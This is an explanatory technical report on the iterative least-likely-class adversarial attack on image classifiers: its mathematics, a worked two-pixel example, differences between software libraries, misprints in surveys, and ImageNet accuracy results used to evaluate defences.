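# The iterative least-likely-class attack on image classifiers and its use in testing defences

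## Adversarial examples, pixel budgets and one-step attacks

The iterative least-likely-class attack (Iter-LL) is a method for making an image classifier mislabel a picture. It alters the picture in small steps until the classifier assigns the label it rated least probable for the original, without moving any pixel more than a fixed amount from its original value. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the attack, which builds on a simpler one-step method from 2014. Since then, researchers have mainly used it to test the defences they propose, reporting how many attacked images the defended model still labels correctly.

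### From pixels to a loss

A digital colour image is a grid of numbers. Each pixel has three of them, for red, green and blue, and each is normally an integer from 0 to 255, because common image formats spend 8 bits on it. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels is therefore a list of 196,608 numbers. A classifier is a function from that list to a second list, with one raw score, or logit, for every class it knows. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

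$$p(y \mid X) = \frac{e^{Z_y}}{\sum_k e^{Z_k}}$$

Here $X$ is the image, $Z_y$ is the logit of class $y$, and the sum runs over all classes. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. The model predicts the class with the highest probability. Softmax never gives a class a probability of exactly zero, so the remaining classes are ranked too, and one of them is the least likely.

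Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is on a labelled image. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single correct label comes down to

$$J(X, y) = -\log p(y \mid X).$$

A model that gives the right label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it a probability of 0.001 has a loss of about 6.9. A training algorithm uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's weights, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

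An attacker can use the same method but hold the weights fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to the image. The gradient, $\nabla_X J(X, y)$, has one entry for every pixel value. An entry's sign shows which way to change that value to increase the loss, and its size shows roughly how much the loss changes per unit of change in the value. One backward pass through the network computes all 196,608 entries.

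### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used such gradients to search for the smallest change to a picture that would make an image classifier assign it a chosen wrong label. The search almost always succeeded, and the changes were hard to see. In one set of illustrations, AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Szegedy and colleagues named the altered inputs adversarial examples, and the term now covers any input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces early attacks of this kind to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, followed in 2004 by adversarial examples against spam filters.

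Random changes of the same size reduce accuracy far less than adversarial ones. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The noise was so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with about a sixteenth of that noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero.

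### The budget and what it looks like

"Slightly" needs a number. Most of the work around Iter-LL uses the L-infinity norm, which measures a perturbation $\eta$ by its largest change to any one pixel value:

$$\|\eta\|_\infty = \max_i |\eta_i| \le \epsilon$$

The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. It applies to each value in the image separately, so an attacker may change every value by up to $\epsilon$, and leaving one pixel unchanged does not allow larger changes elsewhere.

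Papers state the budget in different units, which causes a lot of confusion. Kurakin and colleagues measure it on the 0 to 255 scale. Many later papers rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1 and write the budget as a fraction of 255, so $\epsilon = 2$ becomes 2/255, or about 0.008, $\epsilon = 8$ becomes about 0.031, and $\epsilon = 16$ becomes about 0.063. If a model takes pixel values from −1 to 1, these decimals double.

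Kurakin and colleagues tried pixel budgets from 2 to 128 and then kept to 16 or less, reasoning that viewers would see such changes as slight noise or miss them entirely. They reported no test on viewers, and later tests disagree. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged which bird photographs had been tampered with. They did poorly at budgets of 1 and 2, but spotted a majority of the altered images at 4 and more than 80% at 8. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants flagged only 27.4% of altered images at 8 and 42% at 16.

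The difference in attacks probably explains a good part of the gap. In a second test from the 2026 paper, with every image at $\epsilon = 16$, participants picked out 84% of the images made by one attack and about 30% of those made by another. The budget therefore limits the size of a change but does not determine how visible it is. *RAID* (2025), which presents a test set of altered images, declines to call any of them imperceptible. On a standard index of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, they averaged 0.85 at a budget of 8 and 0.63 at 16. As a rough guide, a change of 2 is close to invisible, an alert viewer may notice faint grain at 8, and at 16 the disturbance is often plain to anyone who looks for it, especially in smooth areas such as sky.

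People can notice the noise without being fooled by it. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that people made relatively few mistakes when naming the subject of an altered image, even at $\epsilon = 16$. The alterations still had a small effect. When people were shown two versions of one picture at $\epsilon = 2$ and asked which looked more like some other class, they chose the version altered towards that class 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A neural network that had not been used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time.

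For ordinary classifiers, it is fair to assume that changes within a budget of 8/255 or 16/255 leave an image's true label intact. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) shows an exception, in which changes within 8/255 turn a sea into something a person might also call a mountain. Those images came from attacking one unusual model, which may respond to image features more as people do.

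### The fast gradient sign method

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow, since it had to solve a fresh optimisation problem for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$X^{adv} = X + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true}))$$

Every pixel value moves by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss on the true label. (In practice the attacker also cuts off anything that falls below 0 or above 255.)

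Keeping only the signs of the gradient's entries gives the attacker the best perturbation if the loss is exactly linear near the image. If the gradient has entries $g_i$, a perturbation $\eta$ then raises the loss by $\sum_i g_i \eta_i$. The budget limits each $\eta_i$ separately, so the attacker can maximise each term on its own, choosing $+\epsilon$ where $g_i$ is positive and $-\epsilon$ where it is negative. The total gain is $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, the largest possible within the budget. Even a pixel with a tiny gradient gets the full change, because changing it doesn't limit how much the other pixels can change. If the budget instead limited the perturbation's Euclidean length, a larger change to one pixel would leave less for the others, and the best perturbation would be proportional to the gradient.

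In a made-up but reasonable example, an image has 196,608 pixel values on the 0 to 1 scale, every entry of the gradient has size 0.001, and the budget is 8/255. The sign move raises the loss by about 6.2, enough to cut the probability of the right label from 0.9 to about 0.002. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the terms would cancel and the loss would typically change by about 0.014. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this arithmetic. The largest change to any one pixel stays fixed as images get bigger, but the combined effect grows with the number of pixels, so even a linear model is vulnerable if its input is large enough.

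For logistic regression, a simple two-class linear model, the FGSM step is exactly the worst-case change within the pixel budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale. A change that large would badly degrade a photograph, but the digits stay readable because they are nearly pure black and white. In their best-known example, the network GoogLeNet classifies a panda as a gibbon after a change about as small as an 8-bit image can record.

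Deep networks are not linear, and the results on ImageNet, the large collection of photographs that Iter-LL was made for, reflect this. If the loss were linear, a budget sixteen times larger would raise it sixteen times as much. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports error rates under FGSM of about 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32, so a sixteenfold increase in budget raised the error rate by about six percentage points at most.

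*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) provides more direct evidence by examining the path from an image to its FGSM version. Many networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, and the path crossed many of these pieces, usually more than paths in random directions did. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear explanation, and it does refute the strict version. But the sign move can still work if most of the gradient's signs stay the same over some distance, and the ImageNet figures suggest that they do so over a short one. The basic iterative method and projected gradient descent (PGD) address this by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each.

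### Kinds of attack, and training against them

FGSM is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as success, while a targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong label. To make FGSM targeted, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen label and subtracts the sign term instead of adding it, to lower that loss. Choosing the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability gives the one-step least-likely-class attack (Step-LL). None of these attacks is guaranteed to succeed, and the model may still label the altered image correctly.

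All of these attacks need the model's gradients, so they are white-box attacks. A black-box attacker cannot compute gradients and may only be able to submit images and see the model's answers. NIST explains that white-box testing shows how a system performs in the worst case, even though a real criminal would probably have less access.

A black-box attacker can also manage without the target model's gradients, because an image made to fool one model often fools another. This transfer is unreliable, though. When Szegedy and colleagues passed altered digits among six small networks, error rates on the receiving network ranged from 2% to 87%.

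Adversarial training, the defence most relevant to the rest of this report, generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the model their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and FGSM-altered digits equal weight in the loss, and their network's error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its average confidence on the images it still misclassified was 81.4%. A good score against the attack used in training is weak evidence of safety, because the model may only have made its gradients useless to that attack, a problem known as gradient masking.

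### ImageNet and the sled dogs

Much of this early work used small images. MNIST has 28 by 28 pixel images of digits in ten classes, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, also in ten classes, such as cats, trucks and ships. The classes in both sets are easy to tell apart, so almost any misclassification is clearly wrong.

The version of ImageNet used in the annual recognition contest has more than 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Many of those classes are close to duplicates. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) sorts similar classes into groups, including a group of 26 terrier classes and a husky group that includes the Eskimo dog, the malamute and the Siberian husky. *Flaws of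 ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that the official labels for weasel, mink, polecat and black-footed ferret are often wrong, mostly because the labellers mixed up the four animals.

An untargeted attack on such a model only pushes the image away from its true label, so the resulting error may be no more than a confusion between similar breeds. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues criticised the existing fast methods because they could produce "uninteresting misclassifications", such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They also needed a method that took little compute, because they planned to attack all 50,000 of ImageNet's validation images with several methods and at many budgets. Their method used the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does, but pushed the image towards the class that the model rated least probable for the clean image. For a well-trained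 model, that class is usually unrelated to the picture, so they hoped to cause errors such as mistaking a dog for an airplane.

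## How the attack changes an image step by step

Iter-LL makes one choice and then runs a loop. The attacker passes the clean image $X$ through the classifier and notes the class with the lowest probability:

$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_y \, p(y \mid X)$$

Starting from the clean image, the attacker then applies the same update a fixed number of times:

$$X_0^{adv} = X, \qquad X_{N+1}^{adv} = Clip_{X,\epsilon}\left\{ X_N^{adv} - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_X J(X_N^{adv}, y_{LL})\right)\right\}$$

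$N$ counts the steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 on the 0 to 255 scale and took slightly more steps than the budget $\epsilon$ has pixel levels. Each pass through the loop has four parts:

1. Run the current image through the network and compute the loss for $y_{LL}$.
2. Backpropagate that loss to get a gradient entry for every pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss.
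4. Pull back any value that has left the budget or the valid pixel range.

### The target and the minus sign

The attacker chooses the target class once, using the clean image, and keeps it for every step. The choice does not depend on the true label, so if the model is badly wrong about the clean image, the least likely class could in principle be the true one. The attack would then push the model towards the right answer.

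The attacker wants to make $\log p(y_{LL} \mid X)$ as large as possible. The cross-entropy loss $J(X, y_{LL})$ is the negative of that quantity, so the update has a minus sign to lower the loss. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) compare this with training. FGSM in effect undoes training by raising the loss on the correct label, whereas Iter-LL lowers the loss on an image paired with a wrong label, as if that pair were a training example.

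As in FGSM, the sign function discards the size of each gradient entry. A pixel value with a gradient of zero stays the same, and every other value moves by $\alpha$. If $\alpha = 1$, the budget is a whole number and the original is an 8-bit image, the pixel values remain whole numbers at every step, so the attacker can save the result as an 8-bit image without rounding.

### The clip

Kurakin and colleagues define the clip for each pixel value separately:

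$$Clip_{X,\epsilon}\{X'\}(x,y,z) = \min\left\{255,\; X(x,y,z)+\epsilon,\; \max\left\{0,\; X(x,y,z)-\epsilon,\; X'(x,y,z)\right\}\right\}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the pixel's coordinates and $z$ is its colour channel. The inner maximum raises any value that is too low, and the outer minimum lowers any value that is too high. The budget and the valid pixel range each set a lower and an upper limit, and the tighter limit applies on each side. With a budget of 16, a value that started at 120 can end anywhere from 104 to 136, but one that started at 250 can end only between 234 and 255. The attacker therefore has less room to change very dark and very bright areas.

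In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues define the clipping step using only the budget, without the pixel limits of 0 and 255. Code based on that definition has to enforce those limits separately, or the attack may produce values such as 260 or −3, which an image file cannot store.

The clip runs after every step, so each gradient is computed on an image that the attacker could submit. If a value reaches the edge of its range and its gradient entry later changes sign, the next step moves the value back inwards.

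### No guarantee, and a predictable cost

This procedure does not guarantee a misclassification. The model may correctly classify every image within the budget, or the loop may miss one that the model gets wrong because the gradients led elsewhere. Kurakin and colleagues acknowledge this, yet call every output an "adversarial image", although in the second paper they sometimes use the more careful term "candidate adversarial image". The loop can also partly succeed by moving the image out of its true class but not into the target class. Both papers score the attack by the model's accuracy, so they count such an image as a success for the attacker.

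Each step of Iter-LL takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The first forward pass can also supply $y_{LL}$, since the loop starts from the clean image. The last gradient is computed on the image before the final step, so checking whether the attack worked takes one more forward pass. Kurakin and colleagues took 20 steps at a budget of 16, so Iter-LL needed about 20 times as much computation as FGSM. For the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the steps at this one budget take a million forward and a million backward passes.

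### A worked example with two pixels

A made-up classifier with two pixel values and three classes is small enough to follow by hand. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the amounts by which the attacker has shifted the two values, and let the scores (the logits) be

$$Z_A = 2 - d_1 - d_2, \qquad Z_B = 1 + d_1 - d_2, \qquad Z_C = d_2.$$

On the clean image, both shifts are zero and the scores are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model correctly predicts A. C is the least likely class, so the attack targets it. The budget is 2 and the step size is 1. Neither pixel is close to 0 or 255, so only the budget limits the shifts.

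The loss for C is $J = -Z_C + \log(e^{Z_A} + e^{Z_B} + e^{Z_C})$. Differentiating it gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial d_1} = p_B - p_A, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial d_2} = -2(1 - p_C).$$

The entry for the second pixel is always negative, so the attack always pushes $d_2$ upward, because increasing it raises C's score and lowers the other two. The first pixel doesn't affect C's score. It only shifts score from A to B, so its best direction depends on which of the two currently has the higher score.

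| | Shifts $(d_1, d_2)$ | Scores A, B, C | $p_A$ | $p_B$ | $p_C$ | Gradient entry for $d_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (0, 0) | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | −0.42 |
| After step 1 | (1, 1) | 0, 1, 1 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 | +0.27 |
| After step 2 | (0, 2) | 0, −1, 2 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.84 | −0.07 |
| After step 3 | (1, 2) | −1, 0, 2 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.84 | +0.07 |
| One step of size 2 | (2, 2) | −2, 1, 2 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.72 | |

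On the clean image, A has the highest probability, so the attack raises $d_1$ to lower it. After one step, A's probability has fallen sharply and B's has risen to 0.42, the same as C's. The gradient entry for $d_1$ has changed sign, so the second step returns $d_1$ to zero while raising $d_2$ to 2. At the third step, A is again slightly more probable than B, so $d_1$ returns to 1. The update would also raise $d_2$ to 3, but the clip returns it to 2. C ends with a probability of 0.84.

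The one-step attack, Step-LL, uses the whole budget based on the first gradient alone. It raises both shifts to 2, but C reaches only 0.72. The second pixel's shift ends at 2 in both attacks, so the difference in results comes from the first pixel. Step-LL shifted that pixel past the point where doing so helped, which raised B to 0.27.

This classifier's scores are exactly linear in the pixels, so the sign change comes from the softmax, which changes the weight of each rival class as the probabilities change. A linear model with only two classes has a single rival, so the sign does not change, which is why one step was enough for the logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked. A deep network with 1,000 classes has many rivals, and its scores are also nonlinear in the pixels.

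The third step gained nothing here. With C's score fixed, C's probability is highest, at 0.86, when $d_1$ is 0.5 and A and B are equally strong. Steps of 1 can't reach 0.5, so $d_1$ would alternate between 0 and 1 for as long as the loop ran.

The example also shows why the target must stay fixed. After the first step, A is the least likely class. An implementation that recomputed the target at every step would use A, the correct label, as its next target. The second step would return both shifts to zero, restoring the clean image, and the cycle would repeat.

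### The basic iterative method and PGD

The basic iterative method (BIM), from the same paper, uses the same loop with the true label and a plus sign:

$$X_{N+1}^{adv} = Clip_{X,\epsilon}\left\{ X_N^{adv} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_X J(X_N^{adv}, y_{true})\right)\right\}$$

BIM increases the loss for the correct class without targeting a particular wrong class. In the two-pixel example, both of its gradient entries stay positive, so it moves to (1, 1) and then to (2, 2), where Step-LL also ended, and stays there. This lowers the probability of the correct class, A, to 0.01, compared with 0.04 under Iter-LL, but raises the probability of Iter-LL's target, C, to only 0.72, compared with 0.84.

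Madry and colleagues brought projected gradient descent (PGD) into this literature with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). *Torchattacks* (2020), which describes a software library of attacks, gives its two formulas as

$$x'_0 = x + \mathcal{U}(-\epsilon, \epsilon), \qquad x'_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)}\left\{x'_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x'_t}\, \ell(f(x'_t), y)\right)\right\}.$$

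The first equation adds uniform random noise within the budget to the clean image. In the second equation, $\ell$ is the loss, $f$ is the model, and $\Pi$ is a projection that replaces an image outside the budget with the nearest image inside it.

Under the L-infinity norm, projection and clipping are the same operation. The permitted images form a box in which each pixel value has its own interval, and the nearest point in an interval to a number outside it is the closer end, which is what clipping returns. The two would differ if the budget limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, because projection would then shrink the whole perturbation by the same factor. Some accounts nevertheless treat projection as a second difference between PGD and BIM. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), for instance, describes PGD as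 projecting "instead of clipping".

The remaining difference is that PGD starts from a random point. BIM and Iter-LL start from the clean image, so they give the same output every time, apart from rounding in the arithmetic. PGD can start again from a different point and may find an adversarial example that the first run missed. According to Papernot, Faghri and colleagues' *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2018), Madry and colleagues regarded BIM as essentially projected gradient descent on the negative of the loss.

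*The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019), which evaluates a defence called SHIELD, describes a targeted form of PGD that takes sign steps to lower the cross-entropy for a chosen class and projects back to a valid image within the budget. If the target is the least likely class, this is Iter-LL with a random start.

### What changes from one implementation to the next

Researchers seldom write these loops from scratch, and the ready-made versions differ in ways that affect the result. Papernot and colleagues built CleverHans, a shared library of attacks, partly to address this problem. Without a standard implementation, a high score may come from a robust model or from a weak version of the attack. The default settings for BIM still vary a lot between libraries. The table lists the defaults of CleverHans, Torchattacks and ARES, another library for testing robustness, on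 the 0 to 255 scale.

| Library | Budget $\epsilon$ | Step size $\alpha$ | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 76.5 | 12.75 | 10 |
| Torchattacks | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| ARES | 4 | 1 | 20 |

The default budget in CleverHans is 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, which suits handwritten digits but not photographs. If a paper reports "BIM with default settings" without naming the library, readers can't tell which settings it used.

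**Step size.** Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) found in *WITCHcraft* that iterative sign attacks are highly sensitive to the step size when they run from a single starting point. Their attack, which draws the step size at random, beat ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 and MNIST without extra computation. The step size also affects how many steps the attack needs. Villalba (2020), in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.iter_fgsm_attack*, sets the number of steps to 1.25 times the budget divided by the step size, so halving the step size doubles the count. Torchattacks can apply the original paper's rule automatically, but that rule assumes a step of one pixel level and doesn't adjust for other step sizes. For a budget of 2, the rule gives 2.5 steps, which Torchattacks rounds down to two.

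Torchattacks lets the user target a random label, or the second or third least likely class instead of the least likely one. To run Iter-LL in CleverHans, the user has to find the least likely class first and pass it in as the target. Without a target or a true label, CleverHans's BIM runs as an untargeted attack on the label the model predicted for the clean image.

In its targeted mode, Torchattacks negates the loss and then adds the gradient step, which is equivalent to subtracting the step without negating the loss. A programmer who both negates the loss and subtracts the step pushes the image away from the least likely class, and a defence tested this way would seem almost perfect. In the two-pixel example, the first such step would move the shifts to (−1, −1) and raise the probability of the correct label from 0.67 to 0.95.

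CleverHans clips pixel values to the valid range only if the user specifies that range. Early Torchattacks code, which survives in Snyk's page of code samples, *How to use torchattacks*, made a more serious error by centring the clip on the current image instead of the original. Each step was smaller than the budget, so the limit never took effect and the perturbation could keep growing. Five steps of 1/255 could move a pixel value by 5/255 under a stated budget of 4/255. This error makes the attack look stronger than it is, while most of the others do the same for the defence.

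**Early stopping.** Torchattacks and CleverHans both run every step without checking whether the image already fools the model. A version that checks can stop sooner and save compute, but the result depends on its stopping rule. In the two-pixel example, the prediction is already wrong after one step, with B and C tied at 0.42. An attack that stopped at the first wrong label would finish there, with half the budget unused and C far below 0.84. An attack that stopped only when the target clearly had the highest probability would finish after step two.

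**Rounding.** Many implementations work with fractions between 0 and 1, so their output may not match the 256 levels an 8-bit file can store. CleverHans's 12.75-level steps and PGD's random start both produce values between these levels. Saving such an image changes the perturbation slightly, and Papernot and colleagues warn that some perturbations are too small for an 8-bit format to record. An attacker who needs a real image file should therefore test the image after rounding it. If the budget is a whole number of levels, rounding to the nearest level keeps each pixel within its limits, because those limits are also whole numbers.

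### A misprint in the surveys

Readers who take the formula from a survey may get a different attack. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) correctly uses $\alpha$ as the step size in its formula for BIM, but its formula for Iter-LL uses $\epsilon$, the symbol for the budget, as the step size.

Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in a survey also titled *Adversarial Examples*, have a more confusing version of the same problem. They label the clip for BIM with $\xi$ and write the step as $\epsilon$, but mix them when defining the clip, using $\xi$ for the upper limit and $\epsilon$ for the lower one. With a budget of 16 and a step of 1, a pixel value could then rise by 16 but fall by only 1. Their formula for Iter-LL uses $\epsilon$ for both the budget and the step. They also write that the attack tries to maximise the cross-entropy loss, although the minus sign in their formula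 means that it minimises the loss for the target class. Wiyatno and colleagues print the update correctly and state that $\alpha$ must be smaller than $\epsilon$.

The misprint matters because a step as large as the budget restricts each pixel value to very few levels. The first update moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient to the edge of the budget, which is exactly Step-LL. From the upper edge, the next update either pushes the value further out, and the clip returns it, or brings it back to its original level. Away from the ends of the pixel range, each value can therefore take only three levels, which are its original level, $\epsilon$ above it and $\epsilon$ below it. The correct attack allows 33 levels at a budget of 16.

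In the two-pixel example, the misprinted attack moves the image to (2, 2), then to (0, 2), then back to (2, 2), and so on. C's probability alternates between 0.72 and 0.84, so the result depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. After three steps it is 0.72, which is no better than the one-step attack and takes three times as much computation.

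## How strength depends on the budget and the number of steps

The number of steps limits how far the loop can carry each pixel value within the budget, and Kurakin and colleagues set that number with a formula based on the budget. With a step size of 1, they ran both BIM and Iter-LL for

$$N = \min(\epsilon + 4,\; 1.25\,\epsilon)$$

steps. They chose the formula heuristically, so that an image could reach the edge of the budget without making the experiments too expensive.

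### The iteration rule

| Budget $\epsilon$ | $1.25\epsilon$ | $\epsilon + 4$ | Steps $N$ | Wrong-way steps a pixel value can afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 6 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| 32 | 40 | 36 | 36 | 2 |

The attack runs for $1.25\epsilon$ steps when the budget $\epsilon$ is at most 16 levels, and for $\epsilon + 4$ steps when it is larger. The two formulas give the same number of steps at a budget of 16.

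A pixel value that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the edge after exactly $\epsilon$ steps. The extra steps are there because gradient signs change between steps. Each step in the wrong direction uses up two steps, itself and the one that undoes it. If $k$ of the $N$ steps go the wrong way, the value can finish at the edge only if $N - 2k \ge \epsilon$. The last column of the table gives the largest $k$ that satisfies this. At budgets of 2 and 4, a single step in the wrong direction leaves the value short of the edge.

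Reversals seem to be common on a real network. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) compared one-step and multi-step perturbations for Inception v3, a Google network that classifies ImageNet photographs. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. If every pixel value in both perturbations were at the edge of the budget, the two would agree on the direction for about 57% of the values, compared with 50% by chance. This conversion is rough because multi-step attacks leave some values short of the edge, as Kurakin and colleagues noticed in their own images at a budget of 32. An image can fool the model without reaching the edge, so the rule only ensures that values can reach it.

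At a budget of 2, the formula gives 2.5 steps, which Torchattacks rounds down to 2. Villalba's code also rounds down, but it leaves out the $\epsilon + 4$ term, so at a budget of 32 with a step size of 1, it takes 40 steps instead of 36.

Rounding 2.5 steps up to three instead of down to two changes which images the attack can produce. With a step size of 1 and nonzero gradients, a pixel value can only be at −2, 0 or +2 relative to its original after two steps, and at −2, −1, +1 or +2 after three. Three steps also use 50% more gradients, so rounding up may well give a stronger attack at this budget than using Torchattacks, which rounds down.

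### Accuracy on an undefended model

In their second 2016 paper, Kurakin and colleagues ran the attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against a normally trained Inception v3. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model ranks the true label as most probable, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the true label is among its five most probable classes.

| Accuracy | Attack | Clean | $\epsilon = 2$ | $\epsilon = 4$ | $\epsilon = 8$ | $\epsilon = 16$ |
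|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | Step-LL | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Top-1 | BIM | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Top-1 | Iter-LL | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Top-5 | Step-LL | 94.0% | 60.0% | 55.6% | 55.1% | 57.2% |
| Top-5 | BIM | 94.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% | 30.2% | 28.8% |
| Top-5 | Iter-LL | 94.1% | 49.3% | 18.8% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

Iter-LL causes most of the loss in accuracy at small budgets. With a budget of 4 and five steps, it already reduces top-1 accuracy to 5.5%. At a budget of 16, the model labels about 350 of the 50,000 images correctly, compared with about 39,000 before the attack.

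BIM gains only 5.5 points from an eightfold increase in the budget. It uses the same budget, step size and number of steps as Iter-LL, so its stall near 26% must come from its different objective. Iter-LL fools the model on nearly all the images where BIM fails, within the same budget, so the stall can't mean that the model is robust on those images.

Raising the budget from 8 to 16 makes Step-LL weaker, and the model's accuracy rises from 27.2% to 29.5%. Every image within a budget of 8 is also within a budget of 16, so the model can't be more robust at the larger one. The single step probably overshoots, as it did in the two-pixel example. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends checking that an attack's success rate rises with the budget. Step-LL fails this check even on a model with no defence, so a failure is a reason to suspect the attack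 before concluding that the model is robust.

In the first 2016 paper, Kurakin and colleagues extended the curves to a budget of 128. They found that top-1 accuracy under FGSM stayed about level up to a budget of 32, then slowly fell almost to zero at 128. This fall is weak evidence of the attack's strength, because at the largest budgets the noise destroys the picture and people can't recognise it either. The altered image no longer clearly has its original label, so it no longer makes sense to call the model's answer an error.

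The iterative attacks made finer changes that left the picture recognisable even at large budgets. BIM beat FGSM at budgets below 48 but did not improve as the budget grew further, which left it far from the worst case. At a budget of 128, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same mid-grey image, because every pixel value from 0 to 255 is within 128 of 128. The model must give all these grey images the same label, which can be right for only one in a thousand of the validation images. Robust accuracy at this budget is therefore at most 0.1%, and any higher figure means the attack failed to find the worst case.

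### Two steps against twenty

The accuracy table doesn't show how much of Iter-LL's gain comes from the larger budget, because the rule also raises the number of steps. Going from a budget of 2 to 16 multiplies the budget by eight and the number of gradients by about seven to ten, depending on how the half step at 2 is rounded. Separating the two effects requires runs with the same budget but different numbers of steps.

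Tramèr and colleagues report such a run with only two steps, a budget of 16/256 (practically the same as 16/255) and a step size of half the budget. The figures below are top-1 error rates on undefended copies of Inception v3.

| Attack | Gradients | Step size | Test images | Error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | 1 | 16 | 10,000 | 69.6% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Step-LL | 1 | 16 | 50,000 | 70.5% | Kurakin and colleagues |
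| Iter-LL, two steps | 2 | 8 | 10,000 | 86.3% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Iter-LL, twenty steps | 20 | 1 | 50,000 | 99.3% | Kurakin and colleagues |

The two-step and twenty-step runs used different test images and different copies of the model. Those differences probably matter little, because the two papers' error rates are within a point of each other both for Step-LL and for clean images (22.0% and 21.7%). The second gradient therefore adds about 17 points of error, and the next eighteen add about 13 more.

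The effect of the later steps is clearer in the share of images that survive the attack. About 30% of the images are still correctly classified after one step, 13.7% after two and 0.7% after twenty, so the last eighteen steps fool the model on about 95% of the images that survive the first two. Top-5 error shows the same pattern, rising from 42.7% with one step to 70.2% with two and 95.6% with twenty.

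Inception v4, a later network in the same family, gives similar results. Tramèr and colleagues report 60.2% error for one step and 78.5% for two. Kurakin and colleagues report 99% for twenty steps, though on only 1,000 images.

The step size also changes between these runs. With two steps of size 8, a pixel value can finish only at its original level or 16 levels to either side, apart from values near 0 or 255. With twenty steps of size 1, it can also finish at many of the levels in between. The improvement therefore comes from both recomputing the gradient more often and controlling the final pixel values more finely, but these experiments don't show how much each contributes. The budget hardly changed, so it can't be the cause.

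Even on an ordinary network, a one-step attack produces a much lower loss than the budget allows. On 1,000 test images, Tramèr and colleagues found that the loss from Step-LL was on average 19% of the loss from an iterative attack.

### How far the steps can reach

Without a random start, an attack that takes $N$ steps of size $\alpha$ can't change a pixel value by more than $N\alpha$. If $N\alpha$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, clipping to the budget is never needed, and the attack's effective budget is $N\alpha$, even if the paper reports $\epsilon$.

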